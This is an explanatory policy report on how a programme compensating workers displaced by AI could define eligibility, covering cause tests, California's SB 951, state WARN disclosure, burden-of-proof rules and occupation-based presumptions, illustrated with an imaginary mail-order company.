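# Defining who counts as displaced when compensating workers for AI automation

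## What a rule for compensating displaced workers has to settle

Compensation for AI automation is money, or help such as training, that a programme gives to people who lose work because artificial intelligence now does it. US governments have tried similar schemes for other shocks, from the farm crisis of the 1930s to the loss of coal-mining and logging jobs since the 1990s. Every such scheme needs an eligibility rule that sets out whose losses qualify, from what causes, within what period, and on what evidence. AI makes this rule unusually hard to write. Leibenluft argues in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, that AI is a general-purpose technology likely to change both blue-collar and white-collar work. AI may also take over only part of a job.

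An imaginary mail-order company with 200 customer-service agents installs an AI system in March that answers most written enquiries. By June it has laid off 60 agents, cancelled the autumn intake of 15 trainees, and cut the hours of the freelancers who write its help pages from 36 a week to 12. That spring it also loses a large retail client whose shoppers had sent about a fifth of all enquiries. In their letter to the laid-off agents, the managers give "efficiency" as the reason and do not mention AI.

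The rule has to settle whom the programme pays. The agents have lost their jobs outright. The freelancers still have work but have lost two-thirds of their income from it. The trainees have missed out on jobs they might otherwise have got, and some will never know those jobs existed. Displacement means losing a job, or a large part of its pay or hours, because the work is no longer wanted from that worker, and not because of the worker's conduct. The term usually covers the agents and can cover the freelancers, so a drafter has to say whether freelancers qualify. Payroll records make employees easy to find, but a freelancer with five clients has no single employer who can confirm the loss. A call centre in another state that used to take the company's overflow calls may also lay people off, and the rule has to say whether they qualify.

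Cause is harder to establish. Because enquiries fell by a fifth, about 40 of the 200 agents would have had too little to do even if the company had never bought the AI system. By this rough estimate, about 20 agents lost their jobs because of AI, but nobody can say which 20. A cause test, which requires that the loss result from a named cause such as AI, therefore has to specify whether AI must be the only cause, the main cause, or one of several. The drafter can also avoid requiring individual proof by using a presumption, which treats everyone in a defined group, such as all customer-service agents laid off after a certain date, as harmed by AI.

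The agents can prove little by themselves, because the evidence about why their jobs were cut is in the company's budgets and its managers' emails. Public explanations are unreliable too. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* describes firms that cut staff for other reasons and then credit AI to please shareholders. An agent who resigned in February, when she heard the system was coming, left before it arrived, while another may keep her job until an upgrade two years later. The rule needs a time window wide enough to include both, or a reason for excluding one.

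### The official definition of a displaced worker

The US government already has a definition, which it uses to count displaced workers, not to compensate them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines them as wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their position or shift was abolished. The definition excludes people whose seasonal job ended or whose own business failed. The figures come from extra questions that the Census Bureau adds every second January to a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The questions cover the previous three calendar years.

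The main analysis adds a condition about tenure. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs that they had held for at least three years. Another 4.1 million had held theirs for less time. More than half of the 7.4 million people who met the basic definition therefore fall outside the count on which the Bureau mainly reports. At the imaginary company the definition gives these results:

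| Person | Displaced worker? | In the main count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent laid off after 11 years | Yes | Yes | Position abolished, more than three years in the job |
| Agent laid off after 14 months | Yes | No | Less than three years in the job |
| Laid-off agent aged 19 at the survey | No | No | Under 20 |
| Freelancer cut from 36 hours to 12 | No | No | Self-employed, and still working |
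| Trainee the company never hired | No | No | Had no job to lose |

The last two rows represent large groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 4.8 million people worked part time because employers had cut their hours or because they could not find full-time work. Another 778,000 unemployed people were new entrants to the labour force. Nobody knows how much of either figure AI accounts for, but the freelancers and trainees would be counted here, if anywhere. A freelancer with even a little paid work counts as employed.

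Someone drafting a benefit could not simply copy the definition, because it relies on what a household member tells an interviewer, and no employer confirms the answer. It also records only the immediate reason for the job loss. An agent replaced by the AI system and one whose job ended when the retail client left could both answer "position abolished".

It also does not take account of what happened afterwards. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of the 3.3 million had found new work. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49 per cent earned as much as before or more, down from about 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier. A drafter has to decide whether someone who soon finds an equally good job has a loss to compensate, and what the programme owes those who end up on lower pay.

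### Why compensate at all

Whether a tenure condition is sensible depends on what the payment is for, and the usual justifications point towards different rules. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and use the proceeds to compensate those who lost income, leaving the country richer and nobody worse off. The same reasoning applies to AI. If the new system saves the mail-order company more than its agents and freelancers lose, the savings are enough to cover those losses in full. Taken strictly, the argument supports a cause test, because the money comes from the gains of one particular change. It also supports wide coverage, since a freelancer who loses two-thirds of her income is plainly worse off. But it shows only that compensation is possible, and a government would still have to collect the tax and pay the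 money out.

A moral version of the argument is now common in Washington. In his endorsement of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton praises its principle that companies profiting from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces.

Leibenluft gives more weight to the experience of loss. He argues that losing a job, an income or a standing in the community does a particular kind of harm, and he distinguishes policies that respond to this harm from help for people who never had the chance to acquire those things. The losses that such policies address are typically large and lasting, and fall on an identifiable group. The agent with 11 years at the company fits that description well and the trainee hardly at all, so his argument supports something like the Bureau's tenure condition. It gives much less support to a cause test,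 because the agent who lost her job when a client left has lost the same things as her colleague who lost hers to AI. Leibenluft himself calls it perverse to give much more generous help to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-wage worker laid off for unrelated reasons.

Governments also compensate people to prevent a political backlash. There is some evidence that this danger is real and that voters care why jobs were lost. In a study of the 2004 US election that Leibenluft summarises, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that voters punished the incumbent party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had rejected a greater share of the workers who applied for trade assistance. If the aim is to prevent backlash, compensation should reach people who blame a policy or a technology for their job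 loss, even if others were hurt more.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest-running attempt to act on these reasons was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme of income support and training for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Congress created it in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 at the urging of President John F. Kennedy, who wanted lower tariffs and argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". To qualify, workers had to prove that they had lost their jobs mainly because a trade agreement had let in more imports. Those who qualified could receive up to 75 per cent of their previous wage for a year, including ordinary unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of allowances if they took part in training. Congress loosened the test in 1974 and later extended the programme to workers whose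 plants moved to Mexico or Canada, to makers of components in 2002, and to service workers in 2009. Under the 2009 law, workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could also claim up to $10,000 of the gap between their old and new pay. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it has since served only workers approved before then.

### The two errors

Anyone who applies an eligibility rule can make two kinds of error. Wrongful exclusion is refusing or missing someone who suffered the loss the programme is meant to compensate, and wrongful inclusion is paying someone who did not.

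Suppose again that AI displaced about 20 of the 60 agents and the lost client displaced about 40. A programme that pays all 60 wrongly includes about 40 of them. A programme that pays only agents who can prove that AI was the major cause will probably pay nobody, since no agent can show that she is one of the 20, so it wrongly excludes about 20. Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error. Without it, a stricter test wrongly pays fewer people but wrongly refuses more.

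In practice, legislators have worried more about wrongly including workers than about wrongly excluding them. Leibenluft recounts how conservatives and business groups attacked TAA as a boondoggle, and how the fear of paying workers whom trade had not harmed created constant pressure to limit the programme's coverage and benefits. In his judgement, this fear kept workers whom trade clearly had harmed from getting aid in time, or at all. Officials certified the first petitions only in November 1969, seven years after the programme began. The imbalance is easy to understand, because auditors can find mistaken payments in the accounts but have no such record of workers who gave up or never applied.

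What counts as an error also depends on the aim. If Congress chose a cause-blind benefit, paid to every displaced worker whatever caused the job loss, it would no longer be a mistake to pay the 40 agents who lost their jobs with the client. A universal payment, which goes to every resident or citizen, would also reach the freelancers and the trainees, along with many people who have lost nothing.

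### Where things stand in December 2026

Mass unemployment has not yet forced a decision on who counts as displaced. The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add roughly 90,000. The rate fell anyway because people left the labour market. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Workers who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for new ones don't raise the unemployment rate, so a low rate cannot rule out displacement. But it is evidence against displacement on a scale that would far exceed ordinary hiring.

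Congress has mostly responded by seeking more information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, counted six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, which prioritized better data and training. GovAI doubts whether anyone can yet reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. A cause test would need both. In July 2026 two senators, one from each party, were still pressing for better figures. Experts who spoke to Roll Call for *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) thought that changed tasks might matter more than mass unemployment.

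No known US government programme pays workers specifically for AI displacement, and it is less certain whether another country has one. In March 2026 two American non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, began a small private scheme called AI Dividend, which pays between 25 and 50 people $1,000 a month for a year. The scheme is for workers who have lost "pay, jobs, or opportunities" to AI, according to a report that BIEN (2026) reproduced. That is much broader than the Bureau's definition and could include the freelancers and perhaps the trainees. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, objected that the scheme does not meet its definition of basic income.

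Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people* describes a trial in which applicants fill in a survey and the organisers contact those who qualify. The initial funding of $300,000 was enough for 25 people for the full year. Organisers can use their own judgement on that scale. A national programme would need a rule that thousands of officials could apply consistently and that a refused applicant could challenge.

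The larger sums on offer are for purposes other than compensation. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a non-profit founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, started with more than $500 million for education and training.

Several bills are pending, and none of them, as sponsors and reporters describe it, would pay a worker on proof that AI took the job:

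- **Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act.** Senator Ron Wyden introduced it in October 2026. It would set federal minimum standards for unemployment insurance, cover more kinds of workers, and let benefits last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent, as Blake sets out in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). The usual maximum is now 26 weeks.
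- **Make AI Work for Americans Act.** Under this September bill, the companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
- **The Casar bill.** Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced it in August. It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the revenue would go to work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

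Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its session in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

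## Testing whether AI caused the job loss

A programme that pays only people who lost work to AI has to decide how large a part AI must have played and who has to prove it. California's legislators rewrote their causal standard twice during 2026 before passing a law on AI layoffs. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form, and no employer has answered yes. Both states have tried to distinguish AI layoffs from others, as a compensation programme with a cause test would have to do before paying anyone.

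### How large a part AI must play

Layoffs at a company of any size usually have several causes. Suppose that the imaginary mail-order company had also hired ten agents too many the year before, so 190 could have done the work of its 200. When the client left and took a fifth of the enquiries with it, the company needed only 152. The AI system then took over enough work to reduce that number to 140. On this reckoning, over-hiring explains 10 of the 60 layoffs, the lost client 38, and AI 12.

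The choice of standard decides whether all 60 agents qualify or none of them:

| Standard | Result for this layoff | Agents paid | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the sole cause | Fails, because two other causes were at work | 0 | Wrongly excludes 12 |
| AI is the main cause | Fails, because the lost client explains more | 0 | Wrongly excludes 12 |
| AI "contributed importantly" | Probably passes, if an official thinks a fifth of the job losses is important | 60 | Wrongly includes 48 |
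| AI is one factor among several | Passes | 60 | Wrongly includes 48 |

US trade law has used "contributed importantly" since 1974 to mean a cause that is important but not necessarily more important than any other. This standard differs from "one factor among several" mainly when AI played a small part. If the AI system explained only two of the 60 layoffs, all 60 workers would still qualify under "one factor among several", the loosest standard, but an official applying the trade-law standard would probably reject their claims.

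"Main cause" can mean the largest single cause or a cause larger than all the others combined. Suppose AI explained 25 of the 60 layoffs, the lost client 20 and over-hiring 15. An official using the first meaning would pay all 60 agents, while one using the second would pay none, because AI explained fewer than half of the layoffs. A drafter who wants this standard should specify which meaning applies.

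None of the four standards identifies the right 12 people, because each is applied to the layoff as a whole. An official could instead ask whether each agent would still have her job if the company had never bought the AI system, which lawyers call a but-for test. This test would be exact, but nobody can answer the question unless the company chose people for layoff by the kind of work they did. The programme could also pay every agent a fifth of the benefit, since AI accounts for a fifth of the layoffs. It would then spend the right amount in total, but each agent displaced by AI would receive only a fifth of what the legislature thought she needed.

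Even the figure of 12 depends on which cause is counted first. If the AI system had come first, it would have cut the number of agents needed from 190 to 175, and the client's departure would then have cut it to 140. AI would explain 15 layoffs and the client 35. Both calculations are correct, and a company that wanted to play down AI's role would use the one that gives 12.

The reason the client left also matters. If the retailer cancelled its contract because it had installed an AI system, then AI explains 50 of the 60 layoffs, and the layoff easily passes the main-cause test. The mail-order company might not know why the retailer cancelled. Workers at the call centre that used to take the overflow are in the same position, because the AI system that ended their jobs belongs to another company. A rule therefore has to specify whether AI used by a company other than the worker's employer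 counts.

### How California arrived at "in substantial part"

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced Senate Bill 951 in February 2026, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. The bill concerned layoff notices rather than compensation. Reyes wanted employers to say when AI caused a layoff, so that the state would have figures to plan with. US federal law and some state laws already require larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff, known as a WARN notice. California's version, the Cal/WARN Act, requires 60 days' notice for layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites with 75 or more.

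The bill's April draft went much further than the autumn version. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the draft defined "technological displacement" as the elimination of jobs caused "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automated technology. It would have applied once 25 workers or 25 per cent of the workforce lost their jobs, whichever was less, and required 90 days' notice. The notice had to name the AI system's vendor and justify the company's decision to adopt the system. At employers with more than 100 workers, those affected would also have had the first chance to bid for other open jobs.

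By mid-May Reyes had cut the notice period to 60 days and replaced the alternative thresholds with a flat 25 workers within 30 days (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 951*, 2026). The June draft raised the threshold to 50 workers and narrowed the definition to layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. Thomson Reuters (2026) was still describing that definition to employers in August.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which lobbies for technology employers, still objected to the narrower wording, saying the bill now depended on a fact "nearly impossible to establish". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 951* (2026), its analysis for a hearing on 1 July, reasoning that businesses make decisions for many reasons, so no layoff is ever likely to be due to AI alone. Its remedy was to widen the standard to "in whole or in substantial part", which more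 layoffs will meet.

The same committee moved the layoff provisions into the existing Cal/WARN Act. The separate rules had used their own definitions of employer and worker, so a community college laying off both staff and contractors might have owed them different notices.

| Stage in 2026 | Part AI must play | Size of layoff | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April draft | "In whole or primarily" | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 90 days |
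| Draft of 14 May | "In whole" (in the clause on hiring) | 25 workers within 30 days | 60 days |
| Draft of 22 June | "In whole" | 50 workers within 30 days | 60 days |
| Committee amendments, July | "In whole or in substantial part" | 50 employees within 30 days, at sites with 75 or more people | 60 days |
| Law signed 30 September | "In whole or in substantial part" | Same as the July text | 60 days |

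The Assembly passed the final text by 56 votes to 15 on 31 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 29 to 10. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September with three other laws on AI at work. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

Chapter 860, the enacted text, is the version to borrow from, because many summaries of the law are out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) prints the full chapter, but the summary above it, marked as verified on 2 October, still lists 90 days' notice, a threshold of 25 workers and a right to bid for other jobs, none of which is in the enacted text. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that legislators also dropped a duty to report when AI ends hiring for a job, and ordered a state study instead.

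The law as signed adds four things to a notice that Cal/WARN already requires:

- the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs that are substantially due to AI or other automation
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the category of AI system or other technology
- a line at the top of the notice stating that it is for a technology displacement.

The Employment Development Department, the state's labour agency, must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide total every quarter. The law did not change Cal/WARN's thresholds or penalties, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes. "Technological displacement" no longer has its own definition, and nobody has defined "in substantial part".

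At the mail-order company, the managers would first check whether 50 agents left within any 30 days. If the company let 20 go each month from April to June, it would owe no notice. If it laid off all 60 in May, the managers would decide for themselves whether the 12 who lost their jobs to AI were a substantial part of the 60. If they decided so, the notice would give the number 12, the occupation and the address, but it would not have to identify the 12 agents. It would also leave out the freelancers, although the June draft had included independent contractors with six months' service. Administrators of a compensation programme that relied on such notices would therefore not know which agents to pay.

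*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job in layoffs* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027 as the starting date for SB 951, but the enacted text sets no date, and most California laws without one take effect on the following 1 January. SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day and which requires human review of automated decisions to dismiss workers, does take effect in July 2027, according to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). The July date most likely comes from confusing the two laws, so employers should probably plan for January. However, the Employment Development Department warned that changes to its computer systems could make a January start unworkable, according to *SB 951* (Ingenito, 2026), a fiscal analysis written for the state Senate in May. The department estimated that the bill, in its broader April form, would cost $1.8 million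 to set up and at least $400,000 a year afterwards.

### What employers file and what they announce

California's notices will rely on employers to say why they cut jobs, which New York already asks them to do. In 2025 its Department of Labor added a box to the state's WARN form for employers to tick if automation was a reason for the layoffs. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a lobby group, told the California committee that employers had since filed more than 160 notices and that none had attributed the job losses solely to AI. That leaves open whether any employer had named AI as one of several causes, but Giella reported in December 2026 that no employer had cited AI in a notice at all.

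Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, gets a very different number by adding up the job cuts that US employers announce and recording the reasons they give. According to Giella, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026. That was 21 per cent of all the cuts Challenger counted, and more than two and a half times the 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

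Chance is a poor explanation for why none of the 160 notices in New York named AI. If one notice in twenty should have named it, the odds of finding none would be less than one in three thousand. If the proper share were one in a hundred, the odds would be about one in five, so the result is compatible with AI layoffs being rare among the employers that file. Rare notices are also compatible with a large national total, because New York counts notices while Challenger counts jobs, and a single company that cuts thousands of jobs can greatly increase Challenger's figure. Challenger's monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, only about 140 of them in December, and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, described November 2026 as a surge after three quiet months.

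The two sources also measure different things. An announced cut is a plan that may take years to carry out and may cover workers in any state, while a WARN notice covers particular workers at a particular site who are about to lose their jobs.

Employers also mean different things when they blame AI. The California committee's analysis gives several examples from early 2026. Oracle laid off 30,000 people, about 18 per cent of its staff, to help pay for AI infrastructure. Reuters reported that Meta was planning cuts partly to offset its AI spending and partly because it expected AI to make the remaining staff more efficient. Jack Dorsey cut 40 per cent of the workforce at the payments company Block and wrote that AI tools combined with smaller teams had changed how to run a company. The agents at the mail-order company, by contrast, lost their jobs because software now does what some of them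 used to do.

A manager could truthfully tell reporters that any of these layoffs was "because of AI". But Oracle could truthfully leave the box empty on a form about automation, because the money went to data centres and no machine took over the work. Its layoffs would also fall outside California's law, which covers technology "replacing or automating employment positions". If legislators want to compensate workers whose employers cut their jobs to buy chips, they will have to write that into the programme's rules.

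### Why employers name AI in public and not on forms

A company can benefit from publicly attributing layoffs to AI. Investors may punish a firm that lays people off because it hired too many or because sales are falling, but the same cuts can look far-sighted if the firm credits new technology. Critics call this practice AI washing. Dorsey was careful to add that Block was not in trouble and that its business was strong.

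The best evidence of AI washing in the California committee's analysis is a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. It found that 55 per cent expected layoffs at their company in 2026, and 44 per cent of those named AI as a top driver. It also found that 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Resume.org sells services to jobseekers and has an interest in striking findings about hiring, and because a manager who emphasises AI may be emphasising a real reason. The survey does suggest that Challenger's total includes layoffs in which AI played little or no part, but it gives no way to work out how many.

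On a government form, by contrast, companies have reason not to cite AI. Ticking the box brings the company no benefit and creates a public record that a union, a journalist or a legislator can use. In a later lawsuit, a worker's lawyer could also compare that record with what the company told its shareholders. Employment lawyers can reasonably advise leaving the box empty when the question is vague. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney quoted by Giella, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

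California's law is more specific, since an employer must describe the technology to fill in the four items. But the employer still decides whether AI played a substantial part. Cal/WARN's civil penalty of up to $500 a day applies to an employer that gives no notice. The amended sections leave open whether it also applies to an employer that gives notice on time but does not mention AI, which is the more likely offence.

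So the true number of AI layoffs is very uncertain. Based on New York's forms, it would be zero in that state. Challenger's total may be too high because of AI washing, or too low because many employers announce nothing. Job cuts that an employer attributes to "efficiency", as the mail-order company did in its letter, would not have been counted as AI layoffs.

Compensation would change employers' incentives again, in a direction that depends on who pays. If a public fund paid $10,000 to each worker whose employer named AI, a company could get its laid-off workers more money at no cost to itself by naming AI in every layoff. If the employer had to pay the $10,000 itself, or faced a higher tax for each AI layoff, it would probably leave the AI box unchecked, as employers have in New York. An employer's statement is therefore useful evidence only when it goes against the employer's interest,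 either because admitting AI's role costs the employer money or because denying it gives up a free benefit for the staff.

### Disclosure in Connecticut and in Congress

Connecticut has followed New York. Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, in June 2026, and it took effect in October. It requires employers' WARN notices to address whether the cuts are connected to the deployment of AI or to other technological changes. Most of the provisions Giella reports concern hiring, such as a duty to tell applicants when a company uses AI in employment decisions.

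"Connected to" is about the loosest standard in use anywhere, and all 60 agents at the mail-order company would meet it. It also covers other technology, so an employer does not have to decide whether a new scheduling program counts as AI. That breadth suits a law meant to collect information, because a mistaken yes costs the state very little, but under a compensation rule every mistaken yes would lead to a payment.

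The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies nationwide to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile the reports for the public. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and three representatives, including a Republican, introduced a House version in June 2026. Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, said the data would also cover changes in hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement.

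A national duty would stop companies from describing the same round of layoffs differently in different states, as they can under the state laws, but it would still rely on employers to judge the cause. California is also trying a source that does not depend on employers' judgment. In May, Newsom ordered the Employment Development Department to build a dashboard that uses unemployment insurance records to track AI's effects on employment in different sectors. These records can show that customer-service jobs are disappearing faster than others, but they cannot establish why a particular agent was let go, and estimating the cause for whole groups of workers has its own difficulties.

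### Making the employer prove it was not AI

Every scheme so far leaves the evidence with employers and gives them no reason to share it. The rules that protect US railway workers in mergers work differently. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated the railways, set them in 1979 when it approved the New York Dock Railway's takeover of a Brooklyn freight terminal, and the industry still calls them the New York Dock conditions.

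A railway employee who believes that a merger has left her without a job or in one that pays less has to identify the transaction and state the facts she relies on. The railway must then prove that something else caused the loss. If it fails, it pays her a monthly allowance, based on her earlier earnings, for up to six years, or for as long as she had worked there if that was shorter. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration committee decides.

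An agent at the mail-order company would show that the AI system installed in March now answers enquiries she used to answer. The company would have to produce its budgets and staffing forecasts to defeat her claim. If 38 of the laid-off agents had worked only on the departed retailer's account, the company could easily prove it, and their claims would fail. It might find it harder to show which 10 of the remaining 22 agents were surplus from the year before. If it could not, the programme would pay all 22 and wrongly include 10 people instead of 48. The company has a strong incentive to find the evidence, and an agent without access to its files only has to raise a credible case.

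The result also depends on the causal standard. If AI had to be the sole cause, the company could defeat the claim by pointing to the lost client, even if it bore the burden of proof. Under a "substantial part" standard, the company has to show that AI's contribution was minor, which it can do only with actual figures.

The method is easier to apply to railway mergers than to AI for three reasons. First, a worker can identify a merger by its date and documents, whereas a company may add AI to its software gradually over two years. Second, railways need the government's approval to merge, and the regulator can require worker protections as a condition. No US company needs permission to install a customer-service system, so a legislature would have to impose the duty on employers generally, including small firms that keep no staffing forecasts and would lose cases because they lacked records.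 Third, the railway pays the allowances itself. If a public fund paid the customer-service agents instead, their employer would have no reason to contest their claims, even though it had the burden of proof.

An employer levy could restore that motive, for example by charging the company part of the cost of each successful claim. Workers would also need to know which system to name in a claim. The April draft of SB 951 would have given them the vendor's name and the company's stated reasons for adopting the technology, but the signed law gives them only the technology's category, and only in layoffs of 50 or more.

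## Defining eligibility by occupation, industry or place

Under the railway rules, an employer can defeat a claim by proving that the worker lost her job for a reason other than the merger. A group presumption can remove the need to establish why a worker lost her job. The legislature names a group, sets a start date and an end date, and pays every member who loses a job between those dates. Lawyers call the presumption rebuttable if the employer or the government may bring evidence against it, and conclusive if nobody may.

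A conclusive presumption might cover every customer-service agent whom a US employer lays off between 1 March 2026 and 28 February 2029. All 60 agents at the mail-order company would qualify by showing what job they did and when it ended. Officials would not need the company's budgets, and it would not matter that the managers' letter gave "efficiency" as the reason. The programme would pay all 60 agents, although AI displaced only 12 of them. It would pay nothing to the agent who resigned in February.

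Eligibility can depend on a worker's occupation, industry or region. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner, uses all three. It would give priority for training and similar help to workers who have lost jobs or may lose them, if they come from an occupation, industry or region that the Secretary of Labor identifies as exposed to AI or to falling demand for labour. Unemployed people and recent graduates would also get priority. No worker would have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of the loss. The bill's list of exposures includes "animation", presumably a slip for "automation".

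### From job title to occupation code

An American occupation list would almost certainly use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which sorts paid work into 867 detailed occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains that the SOC is one of several classifications the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for federal statistics. Each occupation has a six-digit code. Customer service representatives are 43-4051, where 43 stands for office and administrative support and 43-4 for information and record clerks. The drafter has to choose how many digits to list, because listing 43-4 instead of 43-4051 would also cover hotel desk clerks, library assistants and court clerks.

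The code depends on the work a person does, not the job title, so the agents would still be 43-4051 if the company renamed their job. Someone who cannot classify a job can send the Labor Department a form, ETA 741, to have the title matched to a code, according to PRIA's *DOL Seeks Approval to Match Job Titles to Codes Forevermore*. The department already uses these codes to set the wages that employers must offer certain foreign workers. According to its *Technical Release Notes for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Update* (2026), some codes have no wage estimate of their own, and officials may have to merge others.

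OMB designed the list for counting workers and revises it about once a decade. OMB's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) invited public comments for the 2028 edition. A committee of federal agencies drafts changes from those comments, OMB publishes the draft for a second round of comments, and the committee sends final recommendations to the Chief Statistician. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the committee aimed to finish by the beginning of 2027, for use from 2028. A benefit law in force both before and after the change has to specify which edition applies and what happens to workers whose occupation OMB splits or merges. OMB also asks people who propose a new occupation whether any trade association or union relates to it. The answer matters little today, but if an occupation code entitled workers to a year's income support, unions and employers would have good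 reason to lobby over the boundaries between occupations.

The larger obstacle is that officials usually have no record of a worker's occupation. Employers report wages every quarter to the state agency that runs unemployment insurance, and an ordinary report gives each employee's name, Social Security number and pay, according to Evermore and Raderman's *The Case for Enhanced Wage Records*, a Niskanen Center brief. The brief lists Alaska, Connecticut, Louisiana, North Carolina and Wyoming among the states that now collect more. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would have states require an occupation code, the postcode of the main workplace, hours paid and type of worker. The institute estimates that about half the states collect at least some of these fields, but unevenly, so fewer than half may record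 occupation. Warner's bill would give states grants to collect job titles, hours and work locations.

If no occupation code was recorded, an official has to ask the former employer what the worker did, or rely on the worker's account. That is still easier than establishing why the job ended, because an employer has less to lose by describing a job than by explaining a layoff. A code recorded before the layoff is better evidence, since the employer probably chose it with no benefit in mind. Employers and workers may choose titles differently, though, once there is a list of eligible occupations. And a state that starts collecting codes in 2028 will have none for people who lost their jobs in 2026.

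### Workers an occupation list handles badly

Suppose a hotel chain that has never bought an AI system closes a booking office in April because fewer tourists are coming, and its own customer-service agents there lose their jobs. They have the listed code and the right dates, so the programme pays them. If tourism simply fell, the programme has wrongly included them. But if travellers switched to a rival that automated its bookings and cut its prices, AI caused the job losses and the programme may be right to pay, though a test applied to the agents' own employer would miss this.

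One of the mail-order agents spends her mornings answering enquiries, which is listed work, and her afternoons keeping the accounts. The Standard Occupational Classification gives each job a single code. Its coding guidelines assign a mixed job to the occupation that requires the most skill, and consider time spent only if the skill levels are the same. Bookkeeping probably counts as the more skilled work, so she would be coded as a bookkeeping clerk and would not qualify, although AI took over half of her work. The scheme could instead cover anyone who spent at least 40 per cent of their hours on listed work, but officials would then need records of how workers spent their time.

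The freelancers who write the help pages do not appear in state wage records, because those cover only employees. On a federal tax return, a freelancer chooses an industry code for her business but has no occupation code. A freelancer whose hours fell from 36 to 12 over a spring also has no layoff date. To include her, the rule would need a different trigger, such as a one-third drop in self-employment income from one tax year to the next.

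### Certifying whole industries

Industry is easier to establish, because state unemployment insurance agencies already assign each employer an industry code, but it matches the jobs AI displaces less closely. A list that named call centres would cover the out-of-state firm that used to take the mail-order company's overflow calls, but not the company's own 60 agents, because their employer is a retailer.

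The best estimate of how an industry rule would change the number of people eligible comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs because of trade. In 2007 officials approved this assistance one layoff at a time, after a petition from the workers, their union, their employer or a state agency. Congress was considering a proposal that would require officials to investigate whether to certify a whole industry once they had certified three petitions from it within 180 days. Anyone later laid off from a certified industry would qualify automatically. The President and the US Trade Representative could already request such an investigation, but neither had ever done so.

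The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the idea in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), using data from 2003 to 2005. Of the 515 industries with at least one certified petition, 222 would have met the three-petition trigger, and they contained 71 per cent of all the workers certified. Raising the trigger to five petitions would have halved the number of industries to 111. GAO had complete data for only 69 of the 222 industries, and for these it compared the number of workers officials had certified with the number who would have qualified under progressively stricter criteria. It also made a rough projection for the whole programme, which had certified about 118,000 workers in 2005.

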